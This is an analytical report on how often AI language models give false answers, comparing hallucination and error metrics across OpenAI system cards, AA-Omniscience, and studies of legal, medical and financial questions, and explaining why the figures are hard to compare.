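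In April 2025, two new reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, did worse than their predecessor o1 on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of publicly available facts about people. OpenAI (2025) reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, against 16% for o1, in the new models' system card, which describes their tests and risks. The table adds PersonQA figures that OpenAI (2025) had reported two months earlier in the system card for GPT-4.5, a large model without this kind of reasoning.

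| Model | Date of card | Accuracy | OpenAI's "hallucination rate" | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | February 2025 | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| o1 | February 2025 | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| o1 | April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI describes its hallucination rate only as a check on "how often the model hallucinated" and gives no formula. The hallucination rate and accuracy add up to at most 100% in every row, and to almost exactly 100% for o3 and o4-mini on SimpleQA. The hallucination rate therefore appears to be the error rate, meaning the share of all questions that got a false answer, with abstentions making up most of any gap between the sum and 100%.

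OpenAI attributed o4-mini's errors to its size, since smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more true claims and more false ones. It added that understanding the cause would take more research.

The figures support the observation about o3. If the remainders are abstentions, o1 answered 63% of the questions and o3 answered 92%. Answering 29 more questions in every hundred gave o3 about 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. The extra answers were wrong more often than right, which makes sense if o1 had been abstaining on the questions it was least likely to get right. The false share of answers given also rose, from 25% to 36%. The observation does not explain why o3 answered questions that o1 would have declined.

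A model can answer nearly every question without making many errors. GPT-4.5 attempted about 97% of the questions, more than o3, but only about a fifth of its answers were false, because it had learned far more of the facts needed to answer them.

PersonQA results warrant some caution. Between February and April, o1's reported accuracy changed by 8 points and its error rate by 4. OpenAI notes in the later card that it compares new models with the latest versions of live ones, so a name such as "o1" doesn't always refer to exactly the same model. Outsiders also can't inspect the questions. Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test, and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. On SimpleQA, whose questions are public, the increase in errors from o1 to o3 was smaller, from 44% to 51% of questions, and o3 was 2 points more accurate.

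### GPT-5 and its successors

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a set of models, chiefly a fast one, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning one, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports SimpleQA results without web access, and again appears to use "hallucination rate" for the share of all questions answered wrongly. Gpt-5-thinking had an accuracy of 55% and an error rate of 40%, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. Gpt-5-main had an accuracy of 46% and an error rate of 47%, compared with 44% and 52% for GPT-4o. These are small improvements, and the older models had also improved since their first SimpleQA tests.

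The smaller models changed much more. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. It left about half the questions unanswered, which removed almost two thirds of the false answers. The answers it did give were also more reliable, although 54% were still false, compared with 76% for o4-mini.

gpt-5-thinking looked far better on a different test. OpenAI asked models for long, detailed answers, such as biographies of notable people, then had o3 list the factual claims in each answer and check them on the web. When the tested models could not browse, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. One likely reason for the contrast with SimpleQA is that a model writing a biography can leave out a date it is unsure of, but when a SimpleQA question asks for that date, the model has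 to give it or abstain.

The figures closest to real use come from prompts that resemble actual ChatGPT conversations. Browsing was on, as it is by default in ChatGPT, so these figures are not closed-book. A grading model with web access looked for false claims in each response. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the share of incorrect claims, which OpenAI also calls a hallucination rate, was 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking, 12.7% for o3, 9.6% for gpt-5-main and 12.9% for GPT-4o. The share of responses with at least one major error was 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking, 22.0% for o3, 11.6% for gpt-5-main and 20.6% for GPT-4o.

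Responses from gpt-5-thinking contained 7.2 correct claims on average, and 4.5% of claims were wrong, which comes to roughly one incorrect claim for every three responses. Most of these errors were minor, since fewer than one response in twenty had a major error. The share of incorrect claims is the more useful measure for a user who needs every detail to be right, while the share of responses with a major error is more useful for one who needs only the gist.

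The comparison between models is more reliable than the percentages. When people independently assessed the claims that the grading model had extracted, they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grading model tended to correctly identify errors that the people had missed. Still, doubt about a quarter of the verdicts is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. But the same grading model assessed all four models, and its mistakes would have to favour the new ones heavily to produce gaps this large.

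Later system cards don't continue the series cleanly. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking performed on par with its predecessors or slightly better on prompts like those of real conversations. Aigazine, an online magazine, relays these figures from the card:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
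| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In August, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's reasoning model were incorrect and that 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. In the December figures, the model's share of incorrect claims was a quarter of the August level, but its share of responses with a major error was one and a half times as high. A model that had simply become better or worse would be unlikely to move in opposite directions on the two measures, so the prompts, the grading or the way of counting claims had probably changed. The December figures can be compared with each other but not with the August ones.

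*GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025), a blog post that draws on a Mashable report, says OpenAI's documentation put the average hallucination rate at 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. The rate for GPT-5.2 fell when it could browse, which suggests that 10.9% describes answers from memory. GPT-5.1 does better than GPT-5 here, but it is the worst of the three in the other figures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that, with search on, responses containing errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1.

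For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI changed the test again, this time replaying conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. In the system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was much less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to hallucination, and it warns that they don't represent ordinary traffic. The test is good for checking whether known mistakes persist, but it can't measure how often ordinary answers are wrong.

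### The leading models in late 2026

AA-Omniscience compares developers more consistently, and it is closed-book throughout. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, both the highest of any model. The net score is accuracy minus the error rate, so Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It partially answered or abstained on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore roughly 12 out of 21, or 57%.

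Hallucination rates vary widely among other leading models. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The lowest rates of all are 4%, for Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

A low hallucination rate is more useful in a model that also has high accuracy, and the leaderboard's net scores put an upper limit on the accuracy of models other than Fable. Fable, run at three effort settings, has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so no other model scores above 64. The net score is 100 × (*A* − *H*(1 − *A*)), where *A* is accuracy and *H* is the hallucination rate, both as fractions. Argon's *H* is 0.04, so its accuracy is at most about 65%. The table applies the same calculation to the other models,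 assuming that the October figures also come from version 1.1.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% | 79% | about 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | at most about 77% | at least about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | at most about 76% | at least about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | at most about 68% | at most 11% |
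| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% | at most about 65% | at most 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | at most about 65% | at most 4% |

Argon gives a false answer to at most one question in 25, and Fable to about one in eight. But Argon leaves at least a third of the questions without a full answer, compared with about one in eleven for Fable. Fable's extra knowledge is probably worth the extra errors for a first look at an unfamiliar subject. Argon is safer for a figure that will go straight into a calculation, because it abstains more often.

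A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates that it has 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. The two rates for Carbon also show that a model's rate depends on its setting, which someone using the model through another company's product may not know.

### Why version 1 and version 1.1 don't compare

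Fable's 79% can't be compared directly with the 39% that GPT-5 scored in November 2025, because Artificial Analysis changed the test in between. Dropping the easy questions lowers scores even when the models stay the same. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the testers then drop 30 that it and nearly every other model got right, its score falls from 60% to 43% (30 of 70).

Most models score lower on version 1.1, so the 40-point gap probably understates the progress. Leaked questions probably don't explain high scores on the new version. Artificial Analysis found that, across 86 models at the version's launch in October 2026, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. If developers had trained their models on the public questions, those scores should have been higher.

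### When the question leaves something out

The questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience were written to have one clear answer. Users often leave out something the model needs, and *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) measured what happens when they do. The study tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The researchers preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they scored any answers.

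The test used 142 questions, 78 general and 64 specialist, and a second version of each that removed its main subject but kept the same answer key. For example, a question asking which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A sensible reply is to ask which chief the user means. The models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of these underspecified questions and answered the rest.

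Excluding abstentions, 28.9% of answers to clear general questions were false, compared with 67.2% of answers to underspecified specialist questions. The gap was 38 points, give or take about 15, which is well above the minimum of 15 points that the researchers had predicted.

This comparison changes the subject and the clarity of the question at the same time. Removing the main subject from the question raised the share of false answers from 39% to 52% across all the questions. Moving from general to specialist questions had a larger effect in this sample, raising the share from 34% to 57%, with an increase of at least 21 points in each of the five models.

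Three quarters of the false answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", so readers had little warning from the wording. Models hedged in 27% of cases where they guessed at a missing subject and got it wrong, and in 22% of cases where they answered a clear question wrongly, a difference that could be chance. They mentioned the missing information or stated what they had assumed in only 6% of their answers to underspecified questions.

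More than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to provoke common misconceptions, so they are harder than most questions a specialist would ask. Fourteen of the 142 referred to a list of options that the models were not given ("Which of the following…"), and the models answered nearly all of these wrongly. Most of the general questions came from a trivia set without that defect, and 18% of the answers to the clear versions of those trivia questions were false.

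Scoring was also a problem because two raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the team corrected 247 labels afterwards. Sadi and colleagues disclose this along with their other departures from the plan. They ran the models at the lowest available reasoning setting or with reasoning off, and included no proprietary models, so the result may not carry over to Fable or Astra. The size of the effect is uncertain, but a vague question made a false answer more likely in all five models.

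### Knowledge and abstaining

Between 2023 and 2026 the leading models came to know much more. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 38% for GPT-4o to 55% for gpt-5-thinking in under a year, and Fable scores 79% on a harder version of AA-Omniscience than the one on which GPT-5 scored 39%. Some of the gain on SimpleQA could come from guessing more. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a revised version of the test, the research group Epoch AI therefore tells every model that "there's no penalty for being wrong" and asks for its single best guess. This largely removes the effect of a model's willingness to abstain, so the score reflects what the model knows.

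Models have improved unevenly at abstaining. On AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 81% for GPT-5 to 59% for Astra, while Anthropic's rose from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to about 57% for Fable. These comparisons are imprecise because the test changed, and a model that has learned the easier answers has harder questions left to abstain on. But rates have not generally moved towards the 4% of the best Gemini 4 results, and the spread between developers is about as wide as it was in 2024, when Claude 3 Haiku abstained on three quarters of SimpleQA questions and GPT-4o on almost none.

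Most of the fall in false answers among the top models comes from the models knowing more answers. Claude 4.1 Opus failed to answer 64% of the questions correctly, and its error rate was 31%. Fable fails on only 21%, and its error rate is 12%. If Fable abstained as readily as Claude 4.1 Opus did when it lacked the answer, its error rate would be about 10%. With Argon's hallucination rate of 4%, Fable's error rate would be below 1%.

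## Error rates in law, medicine and finance

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience cover many subjects, but a lawyer, a patient or a saver wants to know the error rate in one. Law has the most detailed figures for GPT-4, because American courts publish their opinions and databases record who decided each case, when and how. Researchers can use those records as an answer key for thousands of questions without writing each one by hand.

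### GPT-4 on American case law

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues put more than 200,000 queries to each of four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, and the district courts, where most cases start. They asked fourteen kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what legal rule it established (its central holding).

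For nine of the study's fourteen tasks, existing records supplied the answer. A reply that didn't match the record counted as a hallucination and an abstention did not, so the study's "hallucination rate" is an error rate. Across these nine tasks, it was 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2.

Many writers instead quote a range of 69% to 88%. That range comes from the January 2024 preprint, when Dahl and colleagues had not yet tested GPT-4, and the 69% is the figure for GPT-3.5. A Canadian court repeated the range in *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), which Law360 Canada describes as the country's first case with a citation invented by ChatGPT.

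The other five tasks, such as stating a holding, have no ready-made answer key. For these, the researchers asked each question twice, with some randomness in the model's output, and used GPT-4 to check whether the two answers contradicted each other. A contradiction meant that at least one answer was false. The resulting error rates are minimums, because a model can repeat a mistake and so two answers that agree could both be false.

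The table shows GPT-4's error rates on nine of the tasks. The last two rows are minimums, from about 100 cases per court.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
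| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
| Give any quotation from it | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Name a case it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What are its facts? | at least 46% | at least 75% | at least 71% |
| What is its central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

Dahl and colleagues class the first four questions as the least complex because the answers appear in a case's heading or summary. The next three questions, and one about the year a case was overruled, require some knowledge of the opinion itself. On Supreme Court cases, GPT-4's average error rate rises from 42% on the four simplest questions to 71% on these four harder ones. The study gives only minimum error rates for the most complex questions, so it can't show how much further the rate rises.

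The zero in the second row reflects an easy question, because the prompt included the case's citation to *U.S. Reports*, which contains only Supreme Court opinions. An error rate near 50% on whether a court affirmed or reversed is about what random guessing would produce, since there are only two possible answers.

When asked whether a Supreme Court case exists, GPT-3.5 was wrong 3% of the time and GPT-4 18%. This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 is better at telling real cases from invented ones, because every case in the main test was real and the models tended to answer "yes" whatever the case. A model that always answered "yes" would make no errors on this test, but it would also wrongly confirm every invented case, which is the mistake a lawyer most needs to avoid.

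The prompt also greatly affected the error rate for quotations. The 64% for the courts of appeals comes from prompts that included a few sample questions and answers. Without the samples, GPT-4's error rate on the same task was 0.1%. GPT-4 is unlikely to have quoted obscure opinions correctly 99.9% of the time. It much more likely declined to quote them, and the scoring counted each refusal as a non-hallucination.

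The 58% doesn't measure how often GPT-4 misled practising lawyers, because the researchers spread their sample evenly over the years. The Supreme Court cases go back to 1794, so the sample contains many old decisions that few lawyers ever cite. GPT-4 did better on prominent cases, and its accuracy rose sharply among the tenth that other opinions rely on most. Across the models, errors were least common for Supreme Court decisions of 1953 to 1969 and most common for the oldest and newest. Lawyers often need to ask about the newest decisions, so the bias in the sample doesn't run entirely in one direction.

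### Legal research tools with retrieval

Lawyers normally look up a citation or the author of an opinion in a database. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which own the main American legal databases, began to combine them with chat models through retrieval in late 2023. A Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

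In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested those claims in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar-exam courses. Another 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. One false-premise question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel.

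People with legal training scored every response by hand on whether it was true and whether its citations supported it. The study illustrates the scoring with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The correct answer is yes, under *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

| Response | Coding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
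| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |

*Miranda* is about police questioning, so it does not support the answer. This definition of hallucination is wider than the usual one because it includes true statements with a bad citation. That is reasonable in law, where a court will want to see the authority for a claim. The scheme was otherwise lenient, counting a partly correct answer as correct if nothing in it was false.

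The next table gives the results, with GPT-4 answering closed-book for comparison. The last column shows how many of the complete responses contained a hallucination.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share, without incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | about half |
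| GPT-4 (closed-book) | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Retrieval helped, but much less than the advertising suggested. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, mainly because it gave no full answer to most questions. It could search only a library of practice guides, not case law. Magesh and colleagues found that direct answers from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

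The comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-4, which was instructed to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". This encourages guessing, and models tested on AA-Omniscience get the opposite instruction. With 202 questions, the sampling margin is 5 to 7 points for each system. Judgment calls in the scoring add some uncertainty too, since a fourth scorer who independently re-marked 48 of the responses agreed with the original verdicts 85% of the time.

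Many of the errors involved real documents. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. Another of its answers described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as in force and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which Missouri's highest court struck the law down.

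Stanford HAI, the university institute that summarised the study, argues that such errors may be more harmful than invented cases. A lawyer who follows the link will find a real case with the right name, and must read it to find out that it doesn't support the claim. Longer answers also take more work to check. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's contained more claims and had more chances of at least one error.

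### Newer legal benchmarks and invented cases in court

These results describe GPT-4 models and products that are more than two years old, and newer models do far better on legal work. According to Fortune (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90.9% in May 2026 on BigLaw Bench, a set of tests run by Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. Harvey designed the score to track how well a model carries out legal tasks. A model can lose marks for weak or missing work that contains no factual error, so the remaining 9.1% is not the share of its statements that were false.

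Harvey measures hallucinations separately, on tasks that require a model to reason over several long documents. It divides the number of sentences that contain a hallucinated claim by the total number of sentences, and people review the automatic verdicts. A rate per sentence looks lower than a rate per answer. If errors fall at random and each answer has 40 sentences, a vendor could truthfully report a rate of 1% when about a third of its answers contain at least one false sentence.

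Another of Harvey's tests goes to the opposite extreme. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes 120 tasks in 24 areas of practice and says each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria. The main result is the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion, so a model fails a task for one omission just as it would for ten errors. Harvey also has a set of research questions about US case law, chosen, according to Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench*, because leading models could not solve them even with web search. As with Humanity's Last Exam, low scores on this set are partly a result of how its makers picked the questions.

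Court records show the damage more directly. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and by May 2024 more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of decisions that deal with material invented by AI in court filings. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025.

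A count like this can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with a chat model. The count can rise even while the models improve, because more people use them or because judges and opponents check citations more often. It also misses errors that nobody noticed, so it probably includes a larger share of fabrications, which a search exposes, than of real cases that a model has misdescribed.

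### Medical answers graded by doctors

Most recent tests of models on medical questions rely on doctors' judgments, because medicine has no equivalent of a court database with one recorded answer per question. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains 5,000 realistic conversations between a model and a patient or health worker. For each conversation, doctors listed what a good reply should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. The 262 doctors, who between them had practiced in 60 countries, wrote more than 48,000 such criteria.

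A model writes the next reply in the conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades the reply by checking which criteria it meets. Useful content adds points, and harmful or false content subtracts them. The score is the total divided by the points available. A reply that correctly identifies an emergency but doesn't ask about the patient's medicines would earn only some of the points.

GPT-4o scored 32% on HealthBench and the reasoning model o3 scored 60%. A short reply with no false statements can score 32% if it leaves out most of what the doctors wanted, so GPT-4o's score does not mean that 68% of its medical statements were false. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, o3 scored 32% and GPT-5's reasoning model scored 46%, a large gain within a few months, though OpenAI built the test and supplied the grader.

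*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) is more informative about actual harm. The researchers took 100 real cases in which a family doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated more than 4,000 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient. The researchers then scored 31 models' recommendations against those ratings.

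The worst models made recommendations with the potential for severe harm in about 22% of cases. About three quarters of the errors were omissions, where a model failed to recommend something the patient needed. A closed-book test of short facts would miss nearly all of these omissions. The best models did better on safety than the general doctors who took the same test, so a high rate for one model is weak evidence of what medical AI can do in general. Scores on ordinary knowledge tests predicted a model's safety only moderately.

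### When patients ask the questions

Models do very well on medical exams. GPT-4 scored 75% on a self-assessment for doctors in 2023, and later models do far better on licensing questions. But exam questions clearly state the patient's age, symptoms, history and test results, most of which a frightened user may leave out.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Each person read a description of a medical problem, from a set of ten written by doctors, then said which conditions might explain it and what to do, with choices ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

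The models also received the same descriptions with no person in between. The figures below are averages for the models alone and upper limits for the groups that used them.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chat model did no better than those without one. The transcripts help to explain why users named a relevant condition only a third of the time, when the models can name one 95% of the time. Users often left out details that the model needed, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 70% of the conversations. The models also tended to offer several possibilities, some of them wrong, for users to choose from. Many users then left the relevant condition out of their final answer, even though the model had mentioned it.

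Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received the correct advice to get emergency care.

The exam score and the poor result for users can therefore both be accurate. The exam measures whether a model correctly answers a complete question, while the trial also measures whether an ordinary person can supply a complete question, recognise the right part of the reply and act on it. Sadi and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, since removing the main subject from a question made false answers more common.

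Medical training doesn't fully remove the problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, with a prompt the researchers had written carefully. The doctors evidently gained little from GPT-4, either because their prompts were worse than the researchers' or because they didn't trust its answers over their own.

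A model can help more when it doesn't depend on the user's questions. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A tool based on GPT-4o read the clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. This avoids the main difficulty in the British trial, because the notes already contain most of the information the model needs. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI took part in the study, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

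All these trials used models of roughly GPT-4's ability. Newer models have broader knowledge and may ask better follow-up questions, which could narrow the gap between their exam scores and their performance with users, but they still can't account for a symptom that nobody mentions.

### The 57% figure in finance

In September 2026 several outlets reported that chatbots get financial questions wrong 57% of the time. The figure comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026) by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings, repeating each question five times. The headline figures exclude one retired model, and the other 17 passed on average 43% of the time.

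Calling the other 57% of answers "wrong" is misleading. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that an answer had to contain every required figure, rule, warning and deadline to pass, so an entirely true answer could fail for leaving out one warning.

A rule like this produces low pass rates even from a model that does fairly well on each point. Suppose a question has eight requirements, and a model meets each one independently 90% of the time. It will meet all eight in 43% of its answers (0.9⁸), the same as the average in the study.

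The reasons for failure confirm that omissions were a large part of the total. Randall gives a partial breakdown of these reasons. The last column below multiplies each reason's share by 57% to show how common it was among all answers, assuming that each failed answer has one recorded reason.

| Reason for failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
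| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Out-of-date rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Other reasons | 36.1% | 21% |

About 32% of all answers failed because they were incomplete. Some of the other failures, about 25% of all answers, were for missing risk warnings, so the study doesn't show that 57% of answers were false. The share with a false statement would be below 25% if the incomplete answers had no other faults, but it could be higher if many of them did.

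Omissions can still be expensive, and some of the errors were serious. According to Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a mistake about pension tax that could have cost a saver £17,500. A Claude model invented a rule that graduates moving abroad could stop repaying their student loans. A Gemini model told a borrower that a break from mortgage payments would not affect their credit score, although it could. Some models gave people in debt the common advice to pay off the loans with the highest interest first, which could expose someone behind on rent or council tax to eviction or bailiffs.

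Both articles mention more than 10,000 responses, but the sample is smaller than it sounds because these are repeated answers to the same 121 questions. With 121 questions, the sampling margin for one model with a failure rate near 57% is about 9 points. This makes many of the rankings uncertain, though not the largest gaps. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on, failed 39% of the time, while Haiku failed 82% of the time.

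Difficulty mattered as much as the choice of model. The average pass rate was 12% on the hardest questions, which combined several tax rules and exact figures, and 54% on the easiest, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. Leading models are unlikely to lack knowledge of nearly half of basic personal finance, so the strict rule is probably a large part of why the second figure is so low.

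Saturn credits the work to its own "domain team" in its public summary. Readers cannot tell from the summary or the two articles who wrote the answer key, whether outside experts checked it, who or what graded the responses, or whether the chatbots could search the web. Saturn also has an interest in the result, because its customers are advisers who compete with free chatbots. Its chief executive used the findings to call for regulation of AI advice. The figures may still be right, but they deserve less weight than figures from a test with a published key and independent graders.

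### Other tests of financial answers

An older test shows how much the reported error rate depends on the grading. Investing in the Web, a site that reviews brokers, put 100 questions to ChatGPT and had industry experts judge the replies. DIY Investor reports that 65% were correct, 29% were incomplete or misleading and 6% were entirely wrong. The headline in Davis (2025), in *‘Well-Recognized Issues’*, put the wrong or misleading share at 35%, but counting only the entirely wrong answers would have given 6%.

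Chat models can fail to correct false premises in financial questions, as they do in legal ones. In September 2025 Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. One was how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that the allowance was £20,000 and that ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the figure. A saver who followed that advice could have broken the tax rules.

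Other work finds that models give good advice when exact figures matter less. Taha Choukhmane of the MIT Sloan School of Management and co-authors had 1,000 adults write requests for financial advice, then simulated the lifetime effects of the model's answers. Choukhmane told NPR, in WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, that the model tended to push people to save more and take less risk as they aged. The study was unpublished in August 2026. Its results don't contradict Saturn's, since advice to save more can improve someone's retirement even if it omits a deadline that Saturn's rule would require.

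Professional tests again measure knowledge separately from the ability to use it. NYU Stern's *AI Passes Wall Street's Toughest Exam* evaluates models on the last of the three exams for chartered financial analysts. The University of St. Gallen tested a more practical skill with 2,878 questions about 480 companies' annual reports, which the models had not seen in training. The models interpreted information well but were poor at finding it. A model that can explain an accounting rule may therefore still report a figure from the wrong company or year because it used the wrong page.

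Scores in finance also depend on how answers are graded. BigFinanceBench has 928 research questions and awards points for each step of the work. The leading model in August 2026 scored 67.1% on the steps and 53.4% on the final answers, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*. Some of the failures may be due to errors in the answer key, since a former hedge fund analyst who writes as theagenticanalyst found problems in 12% of the public questions.

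### Why the fields cannot be ranked

Dahl and colleagues found that a late-2023 version of GPT-4, answering from memory, gave false answers to 58% of questions about randomly chosen court cases. Saturn reports an average failure rate of 57% for 17 models from 2026 on finance questions written by its staff, but it counts incomplete answers as well as false ones. Because the two tests differ so much, their similar results don't show that chat models are equally reliable in law and finance.

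The definitions alone can produce almost any ranking. Suppose a model writes a 20-sentence answer with one false sentence and one missing deadline:

| Scoring rule | Result with the false sentence | Result after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey: share of sentences with a false claim | 5% | 0% |
| Magesh and colleagues: any false statement | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated, if the citations hold up |
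| HealthBench: points for each criterion | Loses points twice | Loses points once |
| Saturn: every requirement met | Fail | Fail |

A model with the same faults in both fields would look very good in law and very bad in finance if a law firm used Harvey's rule and a bank used Saturn's.

Difficulty is just as hard to equalise across fields. There is no common scale for comparing a question about who wrote an 1840 court opinion, a headache described in two sentences and a pension question with three interacting tax rules. AA-Omniscience partly addresses this by using one prompt and one grading procedure for law, health and business. But its makers filtered the questions for difficulty, and the remaining legal questions may not be as far from a lawyer's daily work as the health questions are from a doctor's.

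Differences in model version further distort comparisons between the three fields, because the most thorough studies are the oldest. The two legal studies tested versions of GPT-4 from November 2023 and April 2024, and the British medical trial used models from 2024. Saturn's study is much newer, but less is public about its methods. Comparing the fields therefore partly compares GPT-4 with its successors.

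Ranking the fields fairly would require testing the same models in the same month, with the same access to search, on questions drawn at random from those people in each field ask, and marking the answers under one rule. Comparisons within a single study are much safer. Lexis+ AI hallucinated about half as often as Westlaw's tool on the same 202 questions, and a law firm choosing between them in 2024 could have used that result without knowing how well either tool answered questions about pensions.

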